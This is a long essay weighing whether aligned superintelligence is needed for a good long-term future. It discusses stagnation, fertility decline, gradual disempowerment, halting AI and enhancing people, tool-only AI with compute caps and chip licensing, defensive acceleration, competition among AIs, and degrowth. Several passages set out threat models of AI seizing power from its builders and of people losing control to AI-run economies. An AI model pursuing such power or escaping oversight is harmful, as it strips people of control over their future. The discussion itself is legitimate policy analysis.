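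Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying expansion. A reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* notes that longtermists now mostly use the phrase to mean the value lost if expansion fails or is flawed. The argument from stagnation depends on this newer meaning.

The ten-million-year figure counts only the loss from starting late. It is an upper limit rather than a recommended delay, because risk accumulates while people wait. If waiting raised the chance of success from 90% to 91%, but humanity faced a background risk of 0.1% a year in the meantime, about eleven years of waiting would cancel the gain.

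Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed also depends on four assumptions that his critics dispute. The first is that value rises in proportion to resources, so that settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one. The second is that people alive today are replaceable, so that nothing would be lost if they all died painlessly and a different civilisation immediately took over their work. The third is that delay does not affect how good the eventual civilisation will be, and the fourth is that future goods do not count for less merely because they come later.

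The last two assumptions matter most to the length of an acceptable delay. If people discount future goods at 1% a year, a rise from 90% to 91% in the chance of success justifies a delay of little more than one year. Bostrom allowed for some discounting when he argued that the waste is enormous, but the ten-million-year figure does not hold with discounting. The third assumption is factually doubtful because a million years of culture and evolution would probably change what people care about. Anyone who thinks human values are too fragile to pass safely to a machine should also worry about passing them through 40,000 generations.

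The first assumption creates a problem for the argument from stagnation. Over a billion years, the settled supercluster would hold 10³⁰ lives, compared with 10¹³ on the stagnant Earth. By the threshold for premise 4, people who value lives in proportion to their number should give up a guaranteed 100,000 years for a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of the settled future, with extinction otherwise. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a milder example. On proportional views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future beats a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this looks fanatical, and that it gives people a reason to consider moral views on which value has an upper limit. But if that limit is low enough, a long and decent future for humanity on Earth may already achieve a good part of the possible value, in which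 case stagnation is no longer nearly as bad as extinction.

### From "not soon" to "never"

On the impersonal view, 100,000 years of slow progress followed by success would lose only 0.01% of a billion-year future, so stagnation is comparable to extinction only if it never ends. But much of the case for needing AI is about speed, such as the hope that it could compress millennia of research into decades. Even if science without AI moved at a hundredth of its pace over the last century, 100,000 years would bring as much progress as a thousand years at the old pace. That might not be enough to settle the stars, but nobody has shown that it wouldn't be.

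The argument may also be true only by definition. Bostrom's idea of technological maturity includes AGI, so a civilisation without it is immature however much else it has achieved. The important question is how much value a civilisation without AGI would miss if it had fusion power, long healthy lives and a few settlements in space, and we can't answer it from the definition.

Bostrom's view of collapse suggests caution about assuming that a society that stops advancing will never resume. He told UnHerd that many collapses might not be existential catastrophes, because another civilisation could rise hundreds or thousands of years later. A society that has only stopped advancing is better placed to resume progress than one in ruins.

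Two things could still make a halt permanent. Humanity could die out before it ended, which brings back the argument about background risk. Or a world government strong enough to enforce a ban could last so long that its subjects came to see stasis as natural and desirable. The second would be a form of lock-in, which may be hard to achieve without AI. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values almost perfectly, and to run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or more. Human regimes have no such means, and when their rulers die, their successors reinterpret or abandon the founding aims. A government that banned AGI would therefore be giving up the best tool for making its ban permanent.

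This reasoning is far from certain. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he named it as a weak point of his case and called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". If lock-in is infeasible even with AGI, a permanent ban looks less likely still. If human institutions can achieve lock-in without AGI, permanent stagnation is a real danger.

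### Falling fertility and slowing innovation

The estimate of a thousand years' progress assumed that research continues at a steady pace. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that it will, because low fertility shrinks the population, and the economy with it. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the rate of innovation has been roughly proportional to the size of the economy, so if the economy falls to a tenth of its peak, people will make at most a tenth as many innovations a year.

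Hanson estimates how much innovation remains in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Suppose that an economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks, and from then on halves every *H* years. All the output after the peak, added up forever, equals what continued growth would have produced in

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H* / *D*) years.

If *D* is 23.9 years and *H* is 60 years (about 1.5 children per woman), *T* is 43 years. If the peak comes in thirty years, people can then expect the equivalent of 73 more years of innovation at the familiar pace before innovation nearly stops. That total falls to 58 years if the economy halves every 30 years instead, and rises to 92 if it halves every 120.

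Population decline could even cause human extinction. Managerial Econ's *Declining fertility rates* (2023) quotes Hanson's calculation that, from a peak of ten billion, a worldwide average of 1.4 children per woman would end humanity in 1,660 years. It takes about 33 halvings to get from ten billion people to one, and at that fertility rate each halving takes two 25-year generations. Hanson, like most people, thinks this extinction is unlikely, but he thinks it might be hard to restart a culture of innovation long after it was lost.

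In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson predicts several centuries of decline, followed by regrowth led by insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. These groups would lose little when innovation stopped, and might discard much of what people now value. Even if Hanson is right, progress would stop for centuries rather than forever. By Bostrom's arithmetic, that delay would waste almost none of humanity's potential, though the change of values could be permanent.

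The forecast also rests on weak evidence. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explains to Thompson that the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years matters in the long run. Nobody can count those children for decades, so demographers have to forecast from yearly estimates. One of Hanson's readers objects that innovation caused population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation with far fewer people.

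Hanson allows one way to keep the economy growing despite falling fertility, which is for cheap AI of about human level to replace the missing workers. A ban that covers all such AI would rule this out, but a ban on superintelligence alone might not. Falling fertility therefore gives people a reason to want capable machines, but not necessarily superintelligent ones.

### Whether aligned superintelligence would be enough

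Even if unaided humanity would waste most of its potential, superintelligence might waste it too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the future without any AI system turning on its makers. Economies and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Once machines work better and more cheaply than people, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use either to fix the problem.

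In the milder version, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, but direct hardly any of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome. Like the argument from stagnation, their argument judges a future by how much human potential is lost, but it applies that standard to a world that has advanced AI.

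Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account includes feedback that strengthens the trend but leaves out resistance that could weaken it. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they believe is coming. This makes a smooth slide towards catastrophe less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that competition will displace those who resist. Jedlička shows that people would probably fight back, but he doesn't show that they would win, and he expects the conflict itself to be very disruptive.

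An advocate can answer that an aligned superintelligence with the power of a singleton could end the competition that drives people out. But it could also fix one set of values in place for as long as it lasted.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even a free and prosperous civilisation would get its values right by default. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace, do almost anything they want and cause little suffering to animals or machines. It might still fall far short of the best feasible future. Its inhabitants might, for example, own digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or give the resources of space to whoever arrived first.

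One such mistake could remove so much of a future's value because that value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. In a toy model, Forethought multiplies independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, although each factor averages 0.5. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that. These low scores depend a good deal on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too, and if all five factors were perfectly correlated, the average would rise to about 0.17.

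MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more general argument about moral views. They call a view "fussy" if it counts few futures as close to the best, and they find that most plausible views are fussy. If value rises in proportion to resources, a civilisation that filled the Milky Way but went no further would use only one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. If value has an upper limit, but good and bad things count separately, a spacefaring civilisation could lose most of its value by misusing one star system in 10²². MacAskill and Moorhouse find some views that aren't fussy, but think these have serious problems.

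This objection does not make stagnation look better. On a proportional view, a flawed spacefaring future worth 3% of the best possible one is still vastly better than 100,000 years on Earth. The objection challenges the claim that aligned superintelligence would be enough for an unambiguously good future, and it gives people a reason to take more care over how they build it. For example, twenty years of preparation would double the value of success if it raised that value from 3% of the best possible future to 6%.

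### The advocates' replies

MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open the possibility that humanity will hit the target, since people could aim at it deliberately and, with enough skill, reach it even though it is narrow. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill wants society to work towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which it can guide itself to a near-best future, instead of choosing a final destination now. He grants that nobody knows how much people today can influence such things, and considers this the strongest argument against his approach.

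Advocates can also point out that a world without superintelligence contains moral disasters. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. If so, 100,000 more years of life as it is now might be worth less than nothing. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI development to stop, call a civilisation locked into 21st-century values "outright dystopian" in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's companion website.

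A different worry is that success would be hollow. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what they would live for in a "solved world" where nothing practical depends on human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom treats the end of paid work as the shallow part of the problem, since people could learn to live well at leisure. The deeper part is that machines would do everything else better too. Exercise would be pointless if tiny robots could condition the body during sleep, and so would study if a machine could write knowledge into the brain.

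Bostrom gives two main reasons for optimism. The first is that lives in such a world could be rich enough in pleasure, beauty and designed challenges to make up for some loss of meaning. The second is that meaning may not require people to produce anything. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to add value to the world, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, and he offers his own theory in which that can be enough for a meaningful life.

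Hammerton finds the discussion effective but incomplete. Bostrom doesn't explain how much pleasure it takes to make up for a given loss of meaning, and he doesn't defend his theory systematically against its rivals. He also assumes the hard political problems have already been solved, so the book has no answer to lock-in or gradual disempowerment. But he does make a plausible case that human redundancy alone would not spoil a good outcome.

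### Whether unrealised potential is a loss at all

The argument from stagnation rests on the premise that it is a loss if people who could have existed never do. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, directly supports this premise. In the nineteenth century the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Bostrom argues that any view, utilitarian or not, supports the premise if it adds up the good in people's lives without giving a life less weight because it comes later or because there are many others.

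Many philosophers reject even that much. On Jan Narveson's person-affecting view, nobody has a duty to bring more people into existence, so if everyone freely chose to have no children, human extinction would wrong no one. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist have no standing to reject a principle. On both views, extinction by AI is much worse than 100,000 quiet years on Earth, because it kills more than eight billion people and the quiet future deprives nobody of a life.

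Other critics accept that future lives have value but deny that more of them is always better. On critical-level views, only lives above a certain standard add value, so a galaxy full of barely pleasant lives could be worse than an empty galaxy. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, settling space would even be a catastrophe, and humanity would succeed by staying on Earth.

One can also accept the arithmetic without the dismissive attitude toward lesser futures that tends to come with it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the series' authors warns that valuing futures as fractions of the best makes those with small fractions sound barren. Our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, but it would still be a wonderful place to live.

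These objections do not refute a more modest form of the argument. Someone who sees no reason to create extra people can still care how well future people live, and can regret a future in which people still suffer from dementia and chronic pain for 100,000 years. But better medicine would remove most of the reason for that regret, and if Yudkowsky is right about gene therapy and narrowly focused AI, much of that medicine could be developed without superintelligence.

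## Proposals to reach safety without superintelligence, or with it much later

Premise 3 is that nothing except aligned superintelligence would both keep humanity safe and open a far better future. Some of its critics want to stop AI and make people smarter first. Others would keep AI at the level of tools, or build defences that no central authority controls. Each plan also has to address the cumulative danger from engineered pathogens and other inventions, because preventing superintelligence alone would not reduce it.

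### Halting AI and enhancing people first

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and they accept that this would take monitoring and strict enforcement (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?"). Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the same nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* a halt that lasts years, decades or even centuries, until people have good reason to think that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. Narrow AI for biology and medicine would continue, and the list of permitted uses would grow as understanding improved.

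Yudkowsky and Soares think a delay would be wasted if today's researchers just carried on. On their companion website, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they compare the field to alchemy. Alchemists could not tell whether they had found a way to make gold or only felt that they had, and AI researchers, they argue, cannot reliably tell a sound alignment plan from one that only seems sound. They think asking an AI to solve the problem doesn't help, because an AI clever enough to succeed would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and unlike an AI, they would start with ordinary human motives.

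Under the plan, some people would die who would have lived longer with an early, successful superintelligence. Yudkowsky replies that a rushed superintelligence would kill those same people, so the choice is between rushing and doing the job properly, rather than "now or never". He suggests that dying people have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. This answers the objection if the risk from the transition to superintelligence is as high as he thinks. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will find the reply much weaker, because nobody has yet revived a preserved brain and the medicine to do so might require superintelligence.

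The usual objection to human enhancement is that it would take too long. The most developed method is reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of future children. *FAQ*, a 2026 essay defending reprogenetics against this objection, concedes that the method is almost useless if AGI arrives within fifteen years, because the children have to grow up. It predicts that enhancing adults would also take decades. Geneticists can learn which genes matter from the billions of people already alive, whereas an experiment on an adult brain may take a year to produce one data point. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's.

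The essay nevertheless calculates that starting early would help considerably. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, and an early start lets enhanced people make the world safe in forty years instead of fifty. The gain is the chance that AGI arrives between those two dates, which is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that AGI arriving in that decade would certainly be catastrophic. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, the gain would be half as large. On the same assumptions, there is an 87% chance that AGI arrives before year forty, before the enhanced people are ready. If a halt cut the yearly chance to 1%, that 87% would fall to 33%, and the gain from saving ten years would rise slightly, to about 6%. Enhancement therefore depends on the halt, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it cannot run alongside an AI race.

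If developing the method takes ten years, the children take twenty to grow up and they then need fifteen to solve alignment, the halt must last 45 years. Over that time, a background risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 4.4%. Someone who cares only about whether humanity eventually succeeds should accept that risk if the delay raises the chance of a good superintelligence from 50% to anything above 52.3%. However, most people now over forty would die before the halt ended, and the calculation assumes that the halt does not fail early.

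Another objection is that the public may ban enhancement as well. Aguirre lists human bioengineering and eugenics, along with space weapons, among the things that humanity has already decided not to do. A public alarmed enough to forbid artificial successors may not welcome genetically improved ones. *FAQ* expects the legal obstacles to be manageable because millions of parents already use IVF and because almost the same techniques would reduce the risk of disease. Legislators could still allow parents to select genes for health but not for intelligence. But a ban on enhancement is a smaller threat to the plan than a breach of the ban on AI, because the programme would need only one permissive country with good laboratories to go ahead, and a single capable country that ignored the AI ban could end it.

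It is much less clear how enhancement would affect background risk. Brilliant people might design better defences and institutions. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, warns that intelligence augmentation could help against a rogue superintelligence but also create new ways to misuse technology. Sotos's formula supports this concern, because in it the danger grows with the number of people able to end civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the worry about power grabs, and want visibly altruistic candidates, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution. But *FAQ* argues for large-scale enhancement, because wisdom and sanity are probably harder to increase than intelligence, and among many enhanced people some will have them by luck. A method that millions of parents can use will also produce brilliant people whom no institution has selected.

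Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain and favour investing in several other non-AI approaches in parallel. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* would reverse the order, building a safe superintelligence first and then using it to develop enhancement. That is quicker if today's researchers can solve alignment, but it assumes they can do so without the enhancement that was supposed to help them.

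### Keeping AI to the level of tools

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth), and intelligence (skill at mental work). He would let AI development continue but prevent anyone from building systems that score very high on all three. Self-driving cars would be allowed because they are autonomous but narrow, as would AlphaFold, which is superhuman but only predicts the shapes of proteins. He would also allow broad, clever systems that only answer questions, since they lack autonomy. Regulation would get stricter as a system came closer to scoring very high on all three properties.

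Aguirre proposes two measures to enforce this limit. The first is a cap on computing, which he would start at 10²⁷ operations for developing any one model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The first figure was more than any system had used when he wrote in March 2025. The caps could be enforced through the specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make and which can carry hardware that reports their location or stops them working without a fresh licence. The second measure is strict liability. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove fault. Developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face only ordinary liability.

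Many of the benefits people want from AI seem achievable within these limits. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, a general model from 2023. Aguirre argues that physics and medicine already have gifted researchers, who need good tools more than they need digital replacements. He also expects tools to help with safety. They could rewrite vulnerable software so that its security can be proved mathematically, trace where information came from, or find agreements that rival groups would accept. Such tools would reduce background risk by helping existing institutions work better, but by much less than a singleton is supposed to.

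He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that waiting and rushing are not symmetrical, because if AGI turns out to have some great benefit that tools cannot match, people can still build it when they know how to do so safely. He thinks almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. That is true only if the wait is short or if future generations count, since a person of eighty is unlikely to live through forty years of safety research.

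AI tools are also dangerous. A criminal who wants a chemical weapon now has to find and persuade a team of chemists, but a capable AI without safeguards could take their place. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models because users can strip the safeguards from any model they can download. He also expects every level of AI capability to spread eventually, and he is unsure whether society can manage even the tools he would permit.

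Competition would constantly push companies to cross the line. Suppose an AI system needs one minute for each step of a job and a person needs ten to check it. A company that skips the check completes eleven steps in the time its careful rival completes one. Aguirre notes that the industry had informally named 2025 the year of the agent, meaning a system that acts on its own. The technical boundary is also blurry. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

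Liability is a sensible response to companies that skip safety checks, because it makes rushing expensive. It has less effect on militaries, which, as Buterin points out, governments usually exempt from safety rules. Aguirre's example of military restraint is that no country has raised an army of genetically engineered soldiers, although one probably could. But such soldiers would take eighteen years to grow up and might not fight much better, so a military gives up very little by not having them. Aguirre's better argument is that AGI would take power away from whoever built it, which gives governments a selfish reason to hold back if they believe this is true of their own AGI as well as their rivals'.

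The cap on computing also weakens over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, a model that needed 10²⁷ operations at the start would need about 10²⁵ five years later, the level at which his plan only starts to require reports. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but it would then cover more and more ordinary hardware. Aguirre accepts this, and claims only that the plan would give people time and some control over the process. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, he adds limits on access and external guardrails, which do not depend on computing and so might last longer.

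### Defensive acceleration

Buterin set out defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* and revised it in *d/acc* (2025). The proposal aims to strengthen defence and disperse power. He argues that these aims are linked because many independent groups can live side by side when defence is easy, but they either fight or submit to the strongest when attack is easy.

His main example from biology is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring and social media analysis caught the last two threats early enough to stop them, but a new virus looks more serious. Within a day of its sequencing, software updates allow pocket air testers to detect it, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from openly available instructions. Filters already clean most indoor air. The outbreak dies away although only about 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps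 and stay home when infected.

For example, if each infected person would normally infect three others, clean air might halve that number to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut their remaining transmission by two thirds, the number falls by another 40%, to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. This doesn't require finding the source of the virus or compelling the other 40% of people, whereas a ban on mirror life has to reach every laboratory.

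In cybersecurity, Buterin favours zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact, such as that they are adults, without revealing anything else. He would also make the owners of hacked equipment liable for catastrophic harm that an AI causes with it, which would give hospitals and power companies a reason to secure their machines. To help people judge information, he points to Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. In his pandemic story, a market showing a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases gives people reason to take this alarm more seriously than earlier ones.

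d/acc gives up less than the other plans do. It accepts growth, and Buterin thinks that delaying technology is very costly and that deceleration "cannot work forever", because whoever cheats gets ahead. What it mostly gives up is the power to prevent a dangerous discovery, so it relies on defence being possible. Barnett and Scher doubt that it is, since biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Nielsen describes an extreme case, a "dominant" recipe for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies people had. He thinks that an easily made self-replicating machine could be one, and that the only protection might be to stop the research that leads to it.

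Nielsen's analysis also contains the best reason to pursue d/acc. Whether a discovery is ruinous can depend on what people built before it. A missile shield has a different effect if it arrives before long-range missiles spread than if it arrives afterwards, and a virus that would devastate today's offices might die out in buildings with clean air. Defence can therefore reduce the number of fatal discoveries, even if it can't reduce it to zero.

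The two aims of d/acc can also conflict. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) describes them as preferences for technology that a small group can use and for defence over attack. Equipment that lets any clinic make a vaccine is decentralised and defensive, but some of the same skills and machines may help a small group make a pathogen. Open instructions for air filters carry no such risk, so the case for d/acc is stronger for some of its technologies than for others.

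Critics from AI safety told Buterin that his programme might suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but that AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. He found this the most compelling objection. He would first rely on legal liability, mainly for users of AI, who decide what it does, but also for the companies that build or host it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week, and each signature would have to cover all the chips or none.

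Supporting such a switch is a large concession for Buterin, a critic of central control. The all-or-nothing design limits the harm it could do, because the three bodies could stop everyone but could not shut down a rival while sparing a friend. Buterin argues that a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. But two years is far too short for Yudkowsky and Soares, who would need decades, and the switch helps only if someone uses it in time.

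### The objection to a single controller

The case for d/acc draws on a more general distrust of rule from one centre, whether by a world government or a superintelligence. The first objection is that such rule concentrates power. Aguirre argues that AGI would concentrate power in the company that controlled it or, if nobody controlled it, in the AGI itself. A population that cannot strike, vote or fight has no way to make its ruler keep a promise, even if the ruler started with good intentions.

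O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures at University College Cork, sees the same danger in how people talk about superintelligence today. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that AI companies present themselves as reluctant guardians against a catastrophe of their own making, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. This is a good reason to examine who benefits from the claim that only superintelligence can save us, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the catastrophe as much as anyone, yet they want to shut those companies down.

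A single controller would also have trouble correcting its mistakes. In *d/acc*, Buterin recalls that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, and that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic. People could discover the WHO's error because independent scientists kept publishing and countries tried different policies. If one body had set policy everywhere and controlled the evidence, people would have had nothing to compare its policy with. An advocate can reply that a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than the WHO, but it could still make some, and a mistake about what people value might not show up in any data.

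The third complaint is that people disagree about what is good. *Aligned to whom?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges enormous disagreement about morality, religion and policy but considers the question moot for now, because nobody can yet put any chosen goal into an AI. That is a fair reason to halt first and debate later, but the question remains, because the book's plan ends with a small group of enhanced researchers building a superintelligence that will act on somebody's values. A controller could be designed to leave people free to live in different ways, but it would still have to decide the limits of that freedom, such as whether parents may raise children to reject the whole arrangement.

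Authoritarian lock-in is a risk even without superintelligence. Barnett and Scher warn that whoever controls the world's computing during a long halt could use it to build an authoritarian state. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in under their own favoured plan as medium, which is lower than under a national race for dominance. This risk is a reason to give any enforcer of a halt a narrow task, such as inspecting large data centres, and to divide its authority among governments that distrust one another.

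### What dispersed power cannot do

A world without a controller has nobody to stop an arms race that everyone dislikes, or a single laboratory that ignores a warning. Buterin recognises this, and writes that decentralisation without defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and staying in power permanently. His position therefore depends on defence beating attack in practice. If it doesn't, dispersing power may itself lead to tyranny.

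The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a slower danger in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. Even if researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems faithfully serve whatever values people give them, competition might still favour worse values. Consciousness, leisure, beauty and care for the weak all use resources, so a competitor that drops them may have more left for growth.

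Carlsmith separates two problems that writers on the subject often conflate. In the first, every party ends up worse off than necessary, as when two countries build huge arsenals though both would rather have spent the money on something else. A binding agreement could in principle solve this, since both want to avoid that outcome. The harder problem arises when having good values is itself a disadvantage. Often it isn't, because someone who wants happy people and someone who wants only paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them. The assumption that good agents can always copy their rivals like this is called strategy-stealing.

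It could fail against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some purpose would not, and could offer the locust nothing in exchange for restraint, because the locust wants to burn it. A competitor that grows 1% faster per generation, from the same start, is twice as large after 70 generations and about 21,000 times as large after a thousand. Good agents may also have more ordinary handicaps, such as refusing to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, and having fragile human bodies to protect.

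How much this matters depends on whether a slower civilisation can defend what it already has. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and concludes that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about a kind of war that nobody has fought. Even if the reader is right, a 20% loss would be one of the largest in this debate, though far smaller than the loss from extinction.

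The AI researcher Beren Millidge offers a more hopeful reply in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, arguing that human values are themselves a product of fierce competition. Evolution made people cooperative because cooperation was advantageous, and the weak learned to band together against anyone who tried to take over. Competition among AI systems might also produce values we would recognise. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* replies that a sufficiently capable AI can work out when cooperation is advantageous and cooperate without valuing friendship. Humans may have needed to value friendship because they could not work this out. If so, the history of our values is poor evidence about what values competition among such AIs would produce.

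Carlsmith says the classic remedy is to prevent or constrain the competition. Doing so brings back the controller that Buterin and Aguirre fear. But his worry is about a world that already has AGI. In a world that stopped at AI tools, people would still do most of the competing, at a human pace and with human needs. His argument is therefore strongest against a future in which many rival superintelligences serve many masters, and much weaker against a long halt.

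### Which plans replace superintelligence

Few of these proposals would rule out superintelligence permanently. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone it until people have dealt with the risks, though its drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project would wait until 2040 so that, as Axios puts it, the world is ready when superintelligence comes. Yudkowsky and Soares would wait longer, but would think it a tragedy if superintelligence were never built. All of them could accept premises 1 to 3 in full, but they dispute premise 4 for the present.

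Buterin's plan ends with a superintelligence that combines humans and machines. He would build AI as tools today, then connect people to it ever more closely through virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces. Whether the result counts as artificial intelligence depends partly on how the term is defined, but the plan clearly relies on more than unaided humans. If many people merged with machines separately, Carlsmith's question about competition would apply to them too.

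Aguirre comes closest to offering a replacement for superintelligence. His closing chapter, on the Keep the Future Human website, leaves humanity free to build more powerful AI later, after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety, but nothing in his argument requires it to. If people reconsidered the choice in a century and declined again, he would have no reason to call that a disaster. He therefore rejects the claim that advanced AI is the only route to a good long-term future, but his position depends on tools, defences and ordinary institutions keeping humanity safe for as long as it declines. If together they held background risk at 0.01% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, which is longer than written history but far short of a million years.

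## The degrowth case against superintelligence

Buterin and Kokotajlo both want economic growth and worry only about its dangers, but advocates of degrowth reject growth as a goal for rich countries. They propose a planned cut in energy and resource use, which Hickel (2021), in *What does degrowth mean*, says should restore the economy's balance with the living world and improve people's lives. If people can flourish in a smaller economy, a future without superintelligence need not be a poor one, and the promise of abundance is a weak reason to accept superintelligence's risks.

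In *On Technology and Degrowth*, Hickel describes degrowth as a selective cut in production. He would produce fewer sport utility vehicles, private jets, weapons and advertisements and less fast fashion and industrial beef, while securing or expanding health care, public transport and renewable energy. He points out that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of growth, counts $100 of tear gas the same as $100 of health care. He also cites models in which ten billion people have decent living standards while warming stays below 1.5°C, though these assume strong gains in efficiency as well as much less inequality. Critics often mistake the proposal for something harsher. *Defining degrowth* (Parrique, 2025) collects descriptions of it as a centrally planned recession, "eco-austerity" and an asceticism like that of the early Christians.

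Hickel says that degrowth research welcomes new technology if it is feasible, ecologically sound and socially just. These conditions might in principle allow superintelligence. Serge Latouche, an early theorist of degrowth, called in 2009 for a moratorium on technoscientific innovation, which would rule out superintelligence. Wilbert recalls this proposal in *Decolonizing the degrowth movements* and regrets that the movement has since largely stopped criticising technology.

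### Pueyo's thought experiment

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo makes the most detailed degrowth argument about superintelligence in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment and that superintelligence emerges in a strictly neoliberal economy, where governments create and support markets but otherwise leave them alone. Several schools of economists hold that firms in such markets tend to maximise their growth, and that growth depends on retained earnings, the money a firm keeps after paying everyone else. Firms that keep more grow faster and come to dominate, much as in natural selection. Competition removes firms that pursue other goals, so the machines can come to pursue growth without any programmer choosing that goal for them.

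For all firms taken together, Pueyo writes retained earnings as

*RE* = *F*(**R**, **L**, **K**; **E**) − **w** · **L** − (**i** + **δ**) · **K** − *g*.

Retained earnings are output (*F*) minus wages (**w**), dividends and interest paid to households (**i**), depreciation of capital (**δ**) and net taxes (*g*). Output depends on natural resources (**R**), labour (**L**), capital (**K**), which includes intelligent machines, and the state of the environment (**E**). The bold letters stand for lists, since there are many kinds of labour, each with its own wage. Dividends that one firm pays to another cancel out, so **i** excludes them.

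With very advanced technology and almost no legal limits, competition would push down every payment that firms make to people. Firms already use AI to target advertising, and Pueyo expects better systems to make people crave goods and identify with their employers, so that they work longer for less. Wages would fall to the minimum people need to survive and work, or to zero if machines did everything more cheaply. He doesn't take full replacement for granted, because many machines need scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles. People might therefore remain cheaper for simple jobs.

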